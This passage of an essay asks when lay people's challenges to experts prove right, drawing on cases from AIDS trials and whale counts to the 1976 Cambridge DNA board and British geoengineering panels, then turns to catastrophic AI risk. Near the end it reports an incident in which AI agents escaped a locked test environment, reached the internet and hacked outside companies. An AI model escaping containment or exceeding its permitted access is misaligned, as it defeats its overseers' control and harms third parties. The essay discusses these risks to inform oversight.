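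Patients had good reason to avoid the placebo. In the trial that led to the approval of AZT, the first AIDS drug, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. But cheating to avoid the placebo also distorted the data. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 20% to 10%, and 30% of the placebo group secretly obtain it. The death rate in the placebo group then falls to 17%, the apparent benefit shrinks from ten percentage points to seven, and researchers need nearly twice as many patients to detect it.

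Some statisticians had already argued for looser trials that resemble ordinary treatment, and the activists' evidence helped them. Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and to allow other medicines. In San Francisco, community doctors compared three doses of inhaled pentamidine, a drug to prevent pneumonia, in 408 patients without a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 1989 on evidence from community trials of this kind.

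The activists were less good at picking drugs. Many of them wanted access to dextran sulfate, which people were importing from Japan, until researchers found that the gut hardly absorbs it. Some pressed regulators to approve drugs that raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, without waiting for evidence on survival. In the Concorde trial of 1,749 people without symptoms, those who started AZT immediately had higher counts, but 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited. Many doctors had made the same mistake about CD4 counts, so this isn't evidence that patients were worse judges. But these cases suggest that having a disease, and even studying it hard, taught people more about trials than about what a drug does in the body.

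### Whales and cod that the counts got wrong

In 1977 the US agency NOAA estimated that fewer than 1,000 bowhead whales were left in the seas off western and northern Alaska. Iñupiat hunters struck 111 whales that year and lost about three-quarters of them. The International Whaling Commission banned the hunt.

NOAA's observers stood on the sea ice and counted whales swimming past in the leads (cracks of open water). They thought the migration stopped when the leads closed. Senior whaling captains, who hunted from the same ice every spring, said it continued. North Slope Borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice* quotes one of them, Harry Brower Sr., saying that many whales were "out in the ice" where nobody saw them pass. Bowheads break the ice with their heads to breathe. According to *What Tradition Teaches*, the hunters estimated that there were 7,000 whales.

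The local government, which took over the count in 1982, tested the captains' claim by using underwater microphones to locate whales by their calls. It tracked some up to 20 kilometres from the edge of the ice. Aerial surveys also found whales too far out for the observers to see. Craig George, a biologist who joined the census in 1980, told Alaska Public Media (*To get count on bowhead whales, North Slope scientists head out*, 2019) that at times the observers had been seeing only a small fraction of the whales.

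Some of the original error came from undercounting whales that passed within view. *Ice-Based Census of Bowhead Whales Migrating Past Point Barrow, Alaska, 1978-1983* puts their number at 3,674, give or take 299, after allowing for poor visibility and hours when nobody was watching. This more careful count from the same ice was nearly four times the official figure, even without the whales beyond view. According to the borough, correcting for distance and closed leads then roughly doubled the estimates.

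The hunters' estimate of 7,000 whales was probably too high, but it was much closer than the official figure. A 1991 survey estimated 8,000 whales, and North Slope Borough's *Ice-Based Census* gives a growth rate of 3.4% a year (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 5.0%). Together, these imply that there were about 5,000 whales in 1977, with a range of roughly 4,000 to 6,300.

Unlike the Cumbrian farmers' advice about grazing, this correction changed the estimate of the risk itself. If there had been fewer than 1,000 whales, hunters would have been striking over 11% of them a year, and the population might well have been heading for extinction. If there were 5,000, they were striking about 2%. By 2011 the estimate was 16,892. The borough has an interest in high estimates, since it openly says that keeping the hunting quota is one of its main goals. But the Whaling Commission accepted the corrections,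 and the evidence includes whale recordings that anyone can listen to.

In Newfoundland, by contrast, experts overestimated the recovery of the northern cod. After Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1977, officials believed that the stock had recovered from foreign overfishing. Fisheries and Oceans Canada wrote of a "phenomenal restoration of cod resources". Inshore fishers, who worked near the coast in small boats, had been catching less since 1982. They said that the stock was shrinking and that offshore trawlers were taking too much. A government-appointed task group could not attribute the falling catches to any one cause. It listed six possible causes, including slower growth of the stock and depletion of local cod by the inshore fishers themselves.

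Scientists had relied partly on how much the offshore fleet caught for each hour of fishing. As a simple model,

catch per hour = q × N / A

where N is the number of fish, A is the area they occupy, and q depends on the boat and its gear. If the stock halves and the remaining fish crowd into half the area, a trawler that can find them catches as many per hour as before. Oceans North's *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse, we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019) describes something like this. Offshore catch rates stayed good in the late 1980s while the trawlers worked a smaller area further south, and inshore catches fell every year despite more effort. An inshore trap stays where it is, so its catch depends on how many fish come to it.

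Government surveys showed the stock dropping steeply from 1987. In 1989 the department's scientists accepted that they had overestimated it and calculated that the department's target would allow a catch of 125,000 tonnes, but the government set the quota at 235,000. It closed the fishery in July 1992. The inshore fishers had therefore noticed a problem before the official assessment reflected it, but the last three years of heavy fishing were mostly a political failure.

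It is harder to say how early the inshore fishers were right. Some fisheries scientists have since argued that the stock was fairly stable until about 1990, and that inshore and offshore evidence agreed until then. Inshore catches can fall even when the stock is stable, because the water is cold or the fish arrive late. Trawler crews had as much experience of cod as the inshore fishers, and their nets were full, so a minister who had decided in 1986 to trust fishermen would still have had to choose between the two groups.

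### What made the children ill?

In 1972 doctors diagnosed leukaemia in the young son of Anne Anderson, who lived in Woburn, a small city near Boston. At the shops and at the hospital, she began meeting other local families affected by leukaemia, and she suspected the tap water, which smelled and tasted bad. Phil Brown and Edwin Mikkelsen report in *No Safe Place* (1990) that officials told her they could not test the water at one person's request. In 1979, after someone dumped barrels of waste near two of the city's wells, the state tested the wells, found industrial solvents including trichloroethylene, and closed them. Anderson and her minister, Bruce Young, then collected cases through a newspaper notice and plotted them on a map.

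State and federal investigators confirmed the excess in 1981. They found 12 cases of childhood leukaemia between 1969 and 1979, compared with an expected 5.3, but could not connect them to the wells. Chance alone would produce an excess that large in about 0.8% of towns of Woburn's size. If all 351 cities and towns in Massachusetts were that size, about three would have one, and families there would be just as sure that something was wrong. Anderson's suspicion deserves more weight than a cluster alone would, because she blamed the water years before anyone found solvents in it.

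The families then helped with the research. More than 200 volunteers surveyed about 5,000 households by telephone. Using this survey, Stephen Lagakos and two Harvard colleagues found in *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn, Massachusetts* (1986) that children with more access to water from the two wells had higher rates of leukaemia. Critics pointed out that many volunteers were local people who knew the theory that the wells were to blame, and that the wells could account for only part of the excess leukaemia.

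A later state study, which Costas, Knorr and Condon published in 2002, compared 19 of the sick children with 37 healthy ones. Children whose mothers had drunk the water during pregnancy had 8.3 times the odds of leukaemia, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 95, so the true effect could be very large or there could be none. The odds rose with the amount of exposure, which supports the families' belief that the water caused the illness. The families were right that the water was contaminated and that there were more cases than expected. They may also have been right about the cause, but 19 children are not enough to be sure.

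The parents who blamed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine for autism began from a similar observation. Their child had been developing normally but stopped talking soon after having the vaccine. Health authorities said that the vaccine did not cause autism. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children in *The Lancet* and reported that the parents of eight of them linked the start of the symptoms to the vaccine. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, after investigators found that Wakefield had misrepresented the cases. A doctor therefore contributed to the parents' error, but many of them had come to the belief on their own.

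Denmark was a good place to test whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, because every resident has a number that links vaccination records to later diagnoses. *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Madsen et al., 2002) followed all 537,303 children born there from 1991 to 1998, about 82% of whom had the vaccine. Their risk of autistic disorder was 0.92 times that of the other children (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24), and diagnoses did not cluster at any interval after vaccination. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) repeated the comparison with 657,461 children born from 1999 to 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The vaccinated children's risk was 0.93 times that of the others (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02), so an average increase of more than about 2% is unlikely.

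Parents had watched their children more closely than any doctor could, and much of what they saw was real. In 2005, Werner and Dawson used home videos of first and second birthdays to show that some autistic children do lose words and social skills. But parents were wrong to blame the vaccine, which children get early in their second year, when parents often notice autism anyway. Suppose 600,000 children are born in a year, 1% of them turn out to be autistic, 90% of those have the vaccine, and their parents first notice something at a random point in the twelve months after the injection. Then about 450 families will notice it within a month of the injection even if the vaccine has no effect on autism.

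Each of those families sees only its own child, so it can't see what would have happened without the vaccine. Watching more carefully doesn't help, because answering that question requires comparison with other children. Memory also introduces errors. *Recall Bias, MMR, and Autism* (2002) found that parents whose children were diagnosed after the publicity about a link between MMR and autism were more likely to date the first symptoms to shortly after the vaccine than parents of similar children diagnosed before it.

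### When lay claims held up

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people can trust their intuition when their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they get prompt feedback on their judgements. The lay claims fit this fairly well if they are sorted individually rather than by the group that made them.

| Claim | Seen many times? | Quick, visible result? | Later evidence |
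|---|---|---|---|
| Farmworkers: sprayers can't follow the instructions | Yes | Yes | Plausible, mostly from testimony |
| Farmworkers: 2,4,5-T makes families ill | No | No | Unproven |
| AIDS activists: patients break trial rules | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| AIDS activists: dextran sulfate should help | Many doses | No | Wrong |
| Whalers: whales pass unseen under the ice | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Inshore fishers: there are fewer cod | Yes | Yes, but ambiguous | Correct, timing disputed |
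| Woburn families: the water is bad | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Woburn families: it causes leukaemia | No | No | Possible |
| Parents: my child lost skills | Watched daily | Yes | Often correct |
| Parents: the MMR vaccine did it | No | No | Wrong |

In most of the successful cases, the experts had also treated as uniform something that varied by place or person. They assumed a standard sprayer who wore gloves, a standard patient who swallowed only the assigned pills, or a migration that always used open water. People who deal with the exceptions every day are well placed to notice when the standard case is rare.

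But people can also appeal to variation to defend a false belief. A parent can accept that the vaccine is harmless on average and still say that their child was unusually sensitive. No study of averages can rule out an effect in a very small group. Hviid and colleagues checked the most obvious groups, such as children with an autistic brother or sister, and found no increase in autism there either. A claim about a local exception is useful only if someone can say where to look for it, as the whaling captains did.

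Repetition and quick feedback aren't always enough to make lay judgments reliable. Some people report headaches and other symptoms whenever they are near a mobile phone or other electrical device. They have experienced this hundreds of times, and the symptoms start immediately. *Electromagnetic Hypersensitivity* (Rubin, Das Munshi and Wessely, 2005) reviewed 31 experiments in which 725 such people didn't know whether a nearby field was on or off. In 24 of the experiments, there was no evidence that they could detect the field or that it caused their symptoms. The symptoms were real, but expecting them was probably enough to bring them on, whereas a hunter's expectations don't affect whether there are whales under the ice.

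This is why it matters that someone can test the claim. Outsiders can then find out whether it is true without first deciding how much to trust a group of whalers or parents.

### The disputes that nobody wrote up

These cases are famous partly because lay people were right. A sociologist who wants to show the value of listening to lay people will naturally choose a dispute in which officials should have listened. A story in which worried residents turn out to be mistaken is also less interesting and may seem unkind. The sources closest to a case are selective too. North Slope Borough's account of the bowhead migration lists four things hunters told biologists that surveys later confirmed, and none that surveys refuted. Perhaps no claims were refuted, or perhaps the account left them out.

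Selective reporting can make lay challengers seem right far more often than they are. Suppose lay people contest 1,000 official claims and are right about 50 of them. If scholars write up 20% of the cases in which lay people were right and 1% of the cases in which they were wrong, the literature will contain ten successes and nine or ten failures. A reader would conclude that lay challengers are right about half the time, when they are right 5% of the time.

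Nobody knows how often lay people are right when they challenge experts, because nobody has a list of all the challenges. Something close to a list exists for suspected cancer clusters. *Cancer Clusters in the USA* (Goodman et al., 2012) reviewed 428 government investigations over about twenty years, many of which began with worried residents. They examined 567 suspected excesses of cancer and confirmed 72, or 13%. Three of those had some link to a suspected exposure, and only one had a clear cause. Many clusters are too small for an investigation to find a cause even if there is one, so a failure to confirm isn't proof that the residents were wrong. Still, Woburn looks like one of the best cases among hundreds rather than a typical one.

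Selection can also hide cases in which lay people were right. Workers who report a missing safety guard and get a new one the same week don't appear in any case study, because such corrections are routine and easy and nobody calls them lay expertise. There may be a great many of them.

Cases are often labelled as lay knowledge only after the outcome is known. Collins and Evans, who want to identify experts before a dispute is over, quote the objection that one can tell who the experts were "only after the dust has settled". Newfoundland's cod fishery illustrates the problem. Its inshore fishers are now a standard example of neglected knowledge. But in 2017, when the cod seemed to be recovering, iNFOnews reported that a union of fish harvesters and plant workers wanted much larger landings, and that its representative said the small fishery was having no effect on the recovery. In March 2018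 a government report put the number of spawning-age cod 30% below the previous year's, a decline that Hakai Magazine's *For the Love of Cod* attributes to an unexpectedly high rate of natural deaths. The union may have been right that fishing was not to blame, but its optimism about the stock proved misplaced, and the episode is unlikely to be taught as a case of lay knowledge.

The whalers were right, however many lay errors have been forgotten, but an official can't use these cases to estimate how likely a new public warning is to be true. The conditions in the table are a better guide than the fame of the examples, but they come from the same biased set of cases, which includes only a few failures for comparison.

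### What can people observe before an unprecedented catastrophe?

Nobody has repeated experience of an event that has never happened, or gets feedback from it in time to learn. A lay estimate of its probability is therefore at best in the same position as the Woburn families' claim about leukaemia. Experts have the same problem, because they haven't seen such an event either.

People may recognize the early signs of an event they have never experienced. Harris (1990) notes in *Executive Summary and Recommendations* that people had fished the northern cod since about 1481. No one alive had seen the stock collapse, but inshore fishers could notice the decline by comparing each year's catch with the last, and they had a decade of bad years before the closure. This kind of knowledge is most likely to help with slow disasters that people can watch getting worse. A catastrophe that arrives within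 days, such as the release of an engineered disease, gives them no series of bad years to compare.

The 2,4,5-T case may be a more useful model for sudden disasters. The sprayers' best claim was about whether people followed the precautions that the safety assessment assumed, which workers see every day, long before any disaster. Such a claim also meets the other conditions, because precautions vary between workplaces in ways an average would not show, and an inspector can check them by arriving unannounced.

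Repeated experience can mislead people about how risky something is. Suppose that skipping a precaution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each time. Someone who skips it 2,000 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing a disaster, and will probably conclude that the precaution is a waste of time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA engineers and managers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster seals in this way, flight after flight, until the *Challenger* broke up in 1986. So it makes sense to believe workers who say that everyone skips a precaution, but to be much more sceptical when they add that skipping it has never done any harm.

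## How have panels of laypeople dealt with earlier technologies feared to be catastrophic?

Lay people were most reliable about things they had seen many times, but the closest precedents for asking the public about an AI catastrophe involve dangers nobody had seen. In 1976, non-specialists in Massachusetts considered the risk of an epidemic of engineered bacteria, and in 2010, groups in Britain considered what might happen if governments dimmed sunlight. The Massachusetts case is now a popular example, and in June 2026 the MIT Museum symposium *Existential Risk, Emerging Technology, and Democracy* marked the case's fiftieth anniversary with discussions that ran from the original dispute to AI.

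### A city puts genetic engineering on hold

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that scientists have joined together. In the 1970s they usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying, say, the genes of a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments, and on 23 June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines. These combined physical barriers, graded from P1 to P4, with weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

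Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the crowded city of Cambridge. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, called public hearings. He warned that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the building and asked the scientists to guarantee that there was no risk. Nobel laureates took opposite sides. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the question.

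The City of Cambridge announced the panel's members in August 1976. The city manager, James Sullivan, said he had considered appointing scientists, but that it would be extremely hard to find any who knew the subject and had not already taken a side. He had also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the partisans would spend their time trying to win over the others.

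He chose Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, who became the chairman; a former city councillor; a structural engineer; a doctor certified in infectious diseases; a public health nurse who was also a social worker; a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board; and a member of a neighbourhood committee. Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science, also served, bringing the total to eight. Some accounts say nine, probably because they include the city's health commissioner, who was to receive the board's report.

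None of the panel's members did research in biology, but they were not a random sample of the city's residents. At least three worked in medicine or public health, including an infectious-disease doctor, who was hardly a layperson on whether a bacterium could make people ill.

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, so its remit did not include whether people ought to alter genes at all. The board could hire consultants, question city staff, and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees.

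According to Spotts in *Science, Technology, and the Public*, the board held 75 hours of hearings and another 25 hours of discussion. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, compares the board to a jury that heard arguments from both sides.

Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) includes recordings of some of those arguments from the earlier council hearings. Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist who wanted the laboratory, said that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. A councillor, David Clem, asked what he would do if one did. Ptashne replied that the probability was extraordinarily low, and Clem told him he had not answered the question. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, spoke about ordinary carelessness, saying "In our labs, people get sick" and recalling that his colleagues poured salmonella down the drain.

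In December the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra rules. The council adopted the board's proposals 9–0 on 7 February 1977. Vellucci voted for them after his own proposal for a complete ban failed, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

### What the board added to the federal rules

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) lists the extra rules, which can be grouped by what each contributed, though several belong in more than one group.

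| Rule | Kind of contribution | Point behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics | Factual question | Could doctors treat an infection? |
| Check the purity of the bacterial strain | Criticism of an assumption | The flask may not contain the weakened strain |
| Use specially weakened bacteria, called EK2, in all P3 work | Criticism of an assumption | Physical barriers may fail |
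| Write a manual and train all staff | Criticism of an assumption | Staff may not know the procedures |
| Monitor workers' gut bacteria and investigate unusual illnesses | Criticism of an assumption | An escape may go unnoticed |
| Keep laboratories free of rodents and insects | Criticism of an assumption | Animals may carry bacteria out |
| Put a technician and a community member on each university's safety committee | Both criticism and value judgement | Senior scientists may miss problems, and others deserve a say |
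| Set up a city committee to review proposals and inspect laboratories | Both criticism and value judgement | Universities may not police themselves well, and the city should have control |
| Ban experiments that need more containment than P3 with EK2 | Value judgement | The city will not accept the most hazardous work |

The board contributed no new facts about genes or bacteria. It came closest with the antibiotic test, but that was a request for information. Researchers often gave bacteria a resistance gene to identify the ones that had taken up the new DNA, so an escaped strain really might resist a common drug.

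Most of the board's additions concerned the gap between written precautions and what happens in a working laboratory. The British farmworkers who sprayed 2,4,5-T had made the same kind of criticism, but they had seen for themselves that gloves were missing, while board members had to get such information from others. King had it because he worked in a laboratory, and some of Vellucci's relatives had it because they washed glassware in university laboratories. The rule about insects had a similar origin. Harvard biologists who opposed the project had pointed out that ants had infested the university's biology building.

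Hayes told Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, that the board had taken the rules from the reports of other groups that had studied the research. The EK2 rule, probably the most important, came from a University of Michigan study. The board therefore mainly chose among precautions that other people had thought of.

The EK2 rule was still a serious precaution. For a rough estimate of what it did, take

number of survivors = cells released × chance that each one survives

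The NIH required that no more than one EK2 cell in 100 million be able to pass on the new DNA under conditions meant to resemble the outside world. Two teaspoons of dense culture can contain ten billion cells. If someone spilled that much, about 100 cells would survive at the permitted limit. If one cell in a thousand could survive, ten million would.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this was too strict. He told Dalton that the combination would be safe enough for P4 experiments, and that he didn't think any of the other 12 sites with NIH funding used it. Hayes answered that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra caution would cause researchers little trouble. The NIH did relax its classifications, but Hayes was probably wrong about the trouble, because the first approved EK2 strain grew slowly and was notoriously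 difficult to work with.

The ordinance also covered research that the NIH did not fund. The federal guidelines applied only to NIH-funded work, so a private company could have ignored them. Clem told GBH News in *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that the city had really only closed this gap and excluded P4 work. This seems to understate what the city did, given the rules on monitoring and inspection. The gap became important when biotechnology companies arrived.

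Before the board existed, the council had also objected that Harvard proposed to do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The historian Robin Scheffler says in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* that scientists "had not considered urban public health". If so, the councillors had found a gap in the assessment without knowing any biology. The board heard the objection but decided that the work could go ahead in the city.

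### Admirers, critics and fifty years of results

Meselson and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, praised the board when it reported. Wald said it had educated itself successfully and "exercised sober judgement", even though it had decided against him. Praise from the losing side suggests that the hearings were fair, but it is weaker evidence that the decision was correct.

In his later history of the dispute, Krimsky argued that the decision mattered less than the demonstration that citizens need not leave such questions to experts. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, considers much of this a myth. Krimsky had sat on the board he was describing, and reviewers of his book accused him of bias. Drawing on Rae Goodell's 1979 work, Leber argues that citizens' committees were already common in Cambridge, and that this one lacked the technical knowledge to assess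 the risk. Harvard and MIT had also campaigned hard, bringing in eminent scientists and getting Nobel laureates to write to the mayor. On this view, the dispute was still an argument between two groups of scientists, now conducted before a new audience.

The point about technical knowledge is fair as far as genetics goes, though it undervalues the doctor and the nurse. The point about the two groups of scientists is harder to answer, because Hayes said that the board had borrowed its rules. Clem similarly said that, as a councillor, he had realised early on that he couldn't evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how scientists had written the guidelines. He concluded that people with an interest in an activity should not regulate it. Collins and Evans would call this discrimination, since he judged the source of a claim and not the risk itself.

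Nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research, in Cambridge or elsewhere. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits to work in the city. Phillip Sharp, who co-founded one of the first, told GBH News that settled rules had made Cambridge attractive. The board therefore avoided a costly mistake by deciding against a ban.

This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it sounds. Most molecular biologists already thought the risk was low, so a board that sided with the majority or approved everything put before it would have reached the same verdict. Fifty years without a disaster are also too few to show that a catastrophe was very unlikely. If disasters happened at random about once every 17 years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in fifty.

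Biologists produced better evidence. They found that bacteria exchange DNA in nature far more than they had realised, and that the laboratory strains of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into EK2 bacteria and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH relaxed its guidelines so quickly that, according to Leber, Harvard never used its new laboratory for P3 experiments.

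The extra rules were probably unnecessary to prevent a disaster. If Meselson was right about the other 12 sites, they worked without the EK2 rule and had no disaster either. But nobody knew in 1976 how the experiments on mice would turn out, and an easy precaution against an unlikely catastrophe can be sensible even if it turns out to have prevented nothing. Time's *Doomsday* called the city's standards "only slightly more strict" than the NIH's, so little was lost if the extra rules were unnecessary. King, who had wanted more, still thinks the rules were a step forward for worker and public safety.

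### Asking the British public about dimming the sun

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale to counteract global warming. Some methods remove carbon dioxide from the air. Others, known as solar radiation management, reflect sunlight. One such method would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. The particles might cool the planet quickly, but they might also disrupt the rains that hundreds of millions of people depend on.

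In 2010, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council paid for the country's first large public dialogue on geoengineering. Ipsos' *Experiment Earth?* describes how 85 members of the public, in three groups, each attended two events, with some attending a third. Scientists explained the technologies and took part in the discussions at every event. Participants mostly preferred removing carbon dioxide to reflecting sunlight, and they liked methods that seemed natural, such as planting trees. They wanted to know whether people could control a technology once it was in use and reverse its effects, how much it would cost, and who would regulate it. They generally supported further research, and many saw geoengineering as something to do alongside cutting emissions.

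The next year, the research councils wanted to know what the public thought of a specific trial before deciding whether to allow it. A project called SPICE planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above Norfolk and pump water up a hose to it, to test equipment that might one day deliver particles to the stratosphere. CSPO's *Exploring Democratic Governance of Solar Geoengineering Research* puts the amount of water at 150 litres, less than two bathtubs.

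Parkhill and Pidgeon ran workshops with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, spending a day and a half in each city. They told participants about climate change, the main kinds of geoengineering, and the planned SPICE trial. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reports that almost everyone was willing to let the trial go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using stratospheric aerosols. Participants asked about unintended effects, whether anyone could undo them, who would be liable, and how countries would agree on what to do.

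The trial involved only water, so anyone assessing its physical hazards would have found very little to worry about. The participants accepted this but still wanted to discuss its purpose.

In *Living the Global Social Experiment*, Macnaghten and Szerszynski held seven focus groups on solar radiation management. They tried to avoid presenting it simply as a remedy for dangerous climate change, and gave more attention to its politics. Their participants were more sceptical. They said the technology might be acceptable if scientists could predict its side effects and countries could govern it fairly, but doubted that either condition would hold. They worried that it could be properly tested only by using it, which would make everyone on Earth part of an experiment.

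This worry is well founded. Suppose a region's annual rainfall typically varies by about 10% around its average, and the particles reduce that average by 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 16 years of data with the particles and 16 years without them. A smaller effect would take much longer to detect. Ending the experiment might also be difficult. The particles would fall out of the air within a year or two, but if carbon dioxide had built up in the meantime, the warming they had prevented would occur quickly.

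### How much of this came from the participants?

Experts had already made most of these points. A 2009 report on geoengineering by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, discussed reversibility and warned that governance might be harder than the engineering. In *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010), the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argued that nobody could properly test stratospheric particles without using them at full scale. The panel that reviewed the SPICE trial included two social scientists and a member from civil society, and asked about the wider implications of the work as well as its safety.

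The participants therefore don't seem to have raised any important fact or objection that was new to all the experts. Their contributions were mainly about values and priorities. They showed which known objections mattered most to people with no professional interest in the subject, and they set conditions for accepting the technology, which are more useful to a decision-maker than a count of supporters and opponents.

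It is hard to tell how many of the questions the participants would have raised without help. Most of them knew little about geoengineering before they arrived, so they learned about it from the organisers, and scientists stayed with them throughout *Experiment Earth?*. Small choices in a briefing can affect people's opinions. When Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon later gave 412 people different descriptions of geoengineering, those who read comparisons with natural processes, such as volcanic eruptions, were more likely to support it.

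Researchers who run focus groups can influence what participants say, just as scientists can. Szerszynski and Macnaghten had argued elsewhere, with other colleagues, that solar radiation management was incompatible with democracy, and their focus groups raised much the same concern. The participants may well have thought of it themselves, since people who distrust politicians can wonder who would control the technology without being briefed. In 44 later focus groups across 22 countries, people also wanted international coordination and doubted that it would work. Still, we can't tell from any of these discussions what people would have said if someone else had designed them.

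Leaving out the briefing would not solve the problem. Buck, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied first impressions through 64 interviews, ten focus groups and a survey of 3,076 people in *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States*. One topic was the belief that somebody is already altering the atmosphere to fight global warming. No such programme exists, so a group that began with this belief would need to hear from an expert before it could say much about a real proposal.

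The Cambridge board also depended on experts, but it heard from scientists who disagreed with each other, and it had 100 hours to compare their views and could ask for documents. This probably helps explain why it produced rules that an inspector could enforce, while the British groups produced general conditions. The board also had a narrower problem and members with medical training, so its procedure doesn't fully explain the difference.

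The power to ask for documents might have made a difference to SPICE. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the project's leader, Matthew Watson, gave two reasons for cancelling the trial in 2012, before the balloon had flown. One was the lack of international agreement on how to govern such research, which the workshop participants had worried about. The other was that two team members had applied for a patent on related technology before the project began, and the rest of the team had learned of it only about a year later. The workshop participants almost certainly didn't know about the patent, and they had no way of finding out. A board that could require the researchers to declare their financial interests might have discovered it without any expertise in atmospheric science.

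## Who outside AI risk research has experience that bears on catastrophic AI risk?

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so lay people lack the kind of repeated experience the Cumbrian farmers had from watching their flocks graze every year. No nurse or electrician has watched an AI system help start an epidemic. If lay claims deserve belief mainly when they rest on repeated experience, lay people have nothing reliable to say about catastrophic AI risk, and asking them will produce only fears and preferences.

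The objection is right about the catastrophe as a whole, but a catastrophe would have to involve ordinary workplaces. Somebody would have to grow a virus in a laboratory, and a cyberattack on a power grid would kill far more people if hospitals couldn't cope without electricity. The people who work in these places know about things that risk modelers take for granted.

Suppose assessors are estimating how many patients would die if attackers used AI to black out a region, and they assume that 95% of hospital generators would start. A maintenance engineer who has run the tests for years knows that the figure is nearer 70%. This correction raises the share of hospitals without power from 5% to about 30%, six times as many. The engineer can make it without knowing anything about AI, because the cause of a blackout doesn't affect whether a generator starts.

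Experience of small emergencies can also mislead. A hospital engineer may have borrowed a generator from the next town after a storm. If an attack blacked out the whole region, every hospital would need its own generator, but the engineer might not think of this because it has never happened. Practitioners can explain how a step works under familiar conditions, but someone else may have to ask whether those conditions would still hold.

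The reply seems weakest for a system that escapes its operators' control, since this might happen inside an AI company, where no nurse or engineer would see it. But plans for preventing it often assume that a person will check what the system does. Office workers who use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) may approve dozens of actions a day, and they know whether they read each one first. This resembles what the British farmworkers knew about missing gloves. An investigator could test what the workers report by inserting a request that nobody should approve.

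A few people also have experience of smaller events of this kind. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of the companies was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The people who dealt with the break-in there have first-hand experience of runaway agents, which most risk researchers have only read about, though computer security specialists are not really laypeople.

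### Laboratory skills that nobody wrote down

Biological weapons are a good test of the reply, because researchers in science and technology studies (STS) were arguing long before chatbots existed about how much making such weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but can't fully put into words.

In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, addressed to American intelligence analysts in 2013, Vogel examined the belief among many officials that biology was "de-skilling", meaning that better tools would soon let people with little training do what once took experts. These officials were alarmed in 2002 when virologists in New York State made a polio virus from materials that anyone could buy. Vogel found that buying the materials was fairly easy, but preparing one of them held the team up until its members learned to recognise, by eye and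 by other senses, when it was ready. People who lacked this skill failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written protocol and free access to materials.

In 2006 the intelligence agencies set up a group of outside biologists and weapons experts to advise them. Vogel also found no sign that the group included historians or social scientists, so the agencies had apparently overlooked people who study how laboratory work gets done.

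In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the argument to AI. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed the weapon sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce it. The factory's staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of tests. She argues that a chatbot's instructions are only another written protocol, and that a beginner can't tell when they are wrong.

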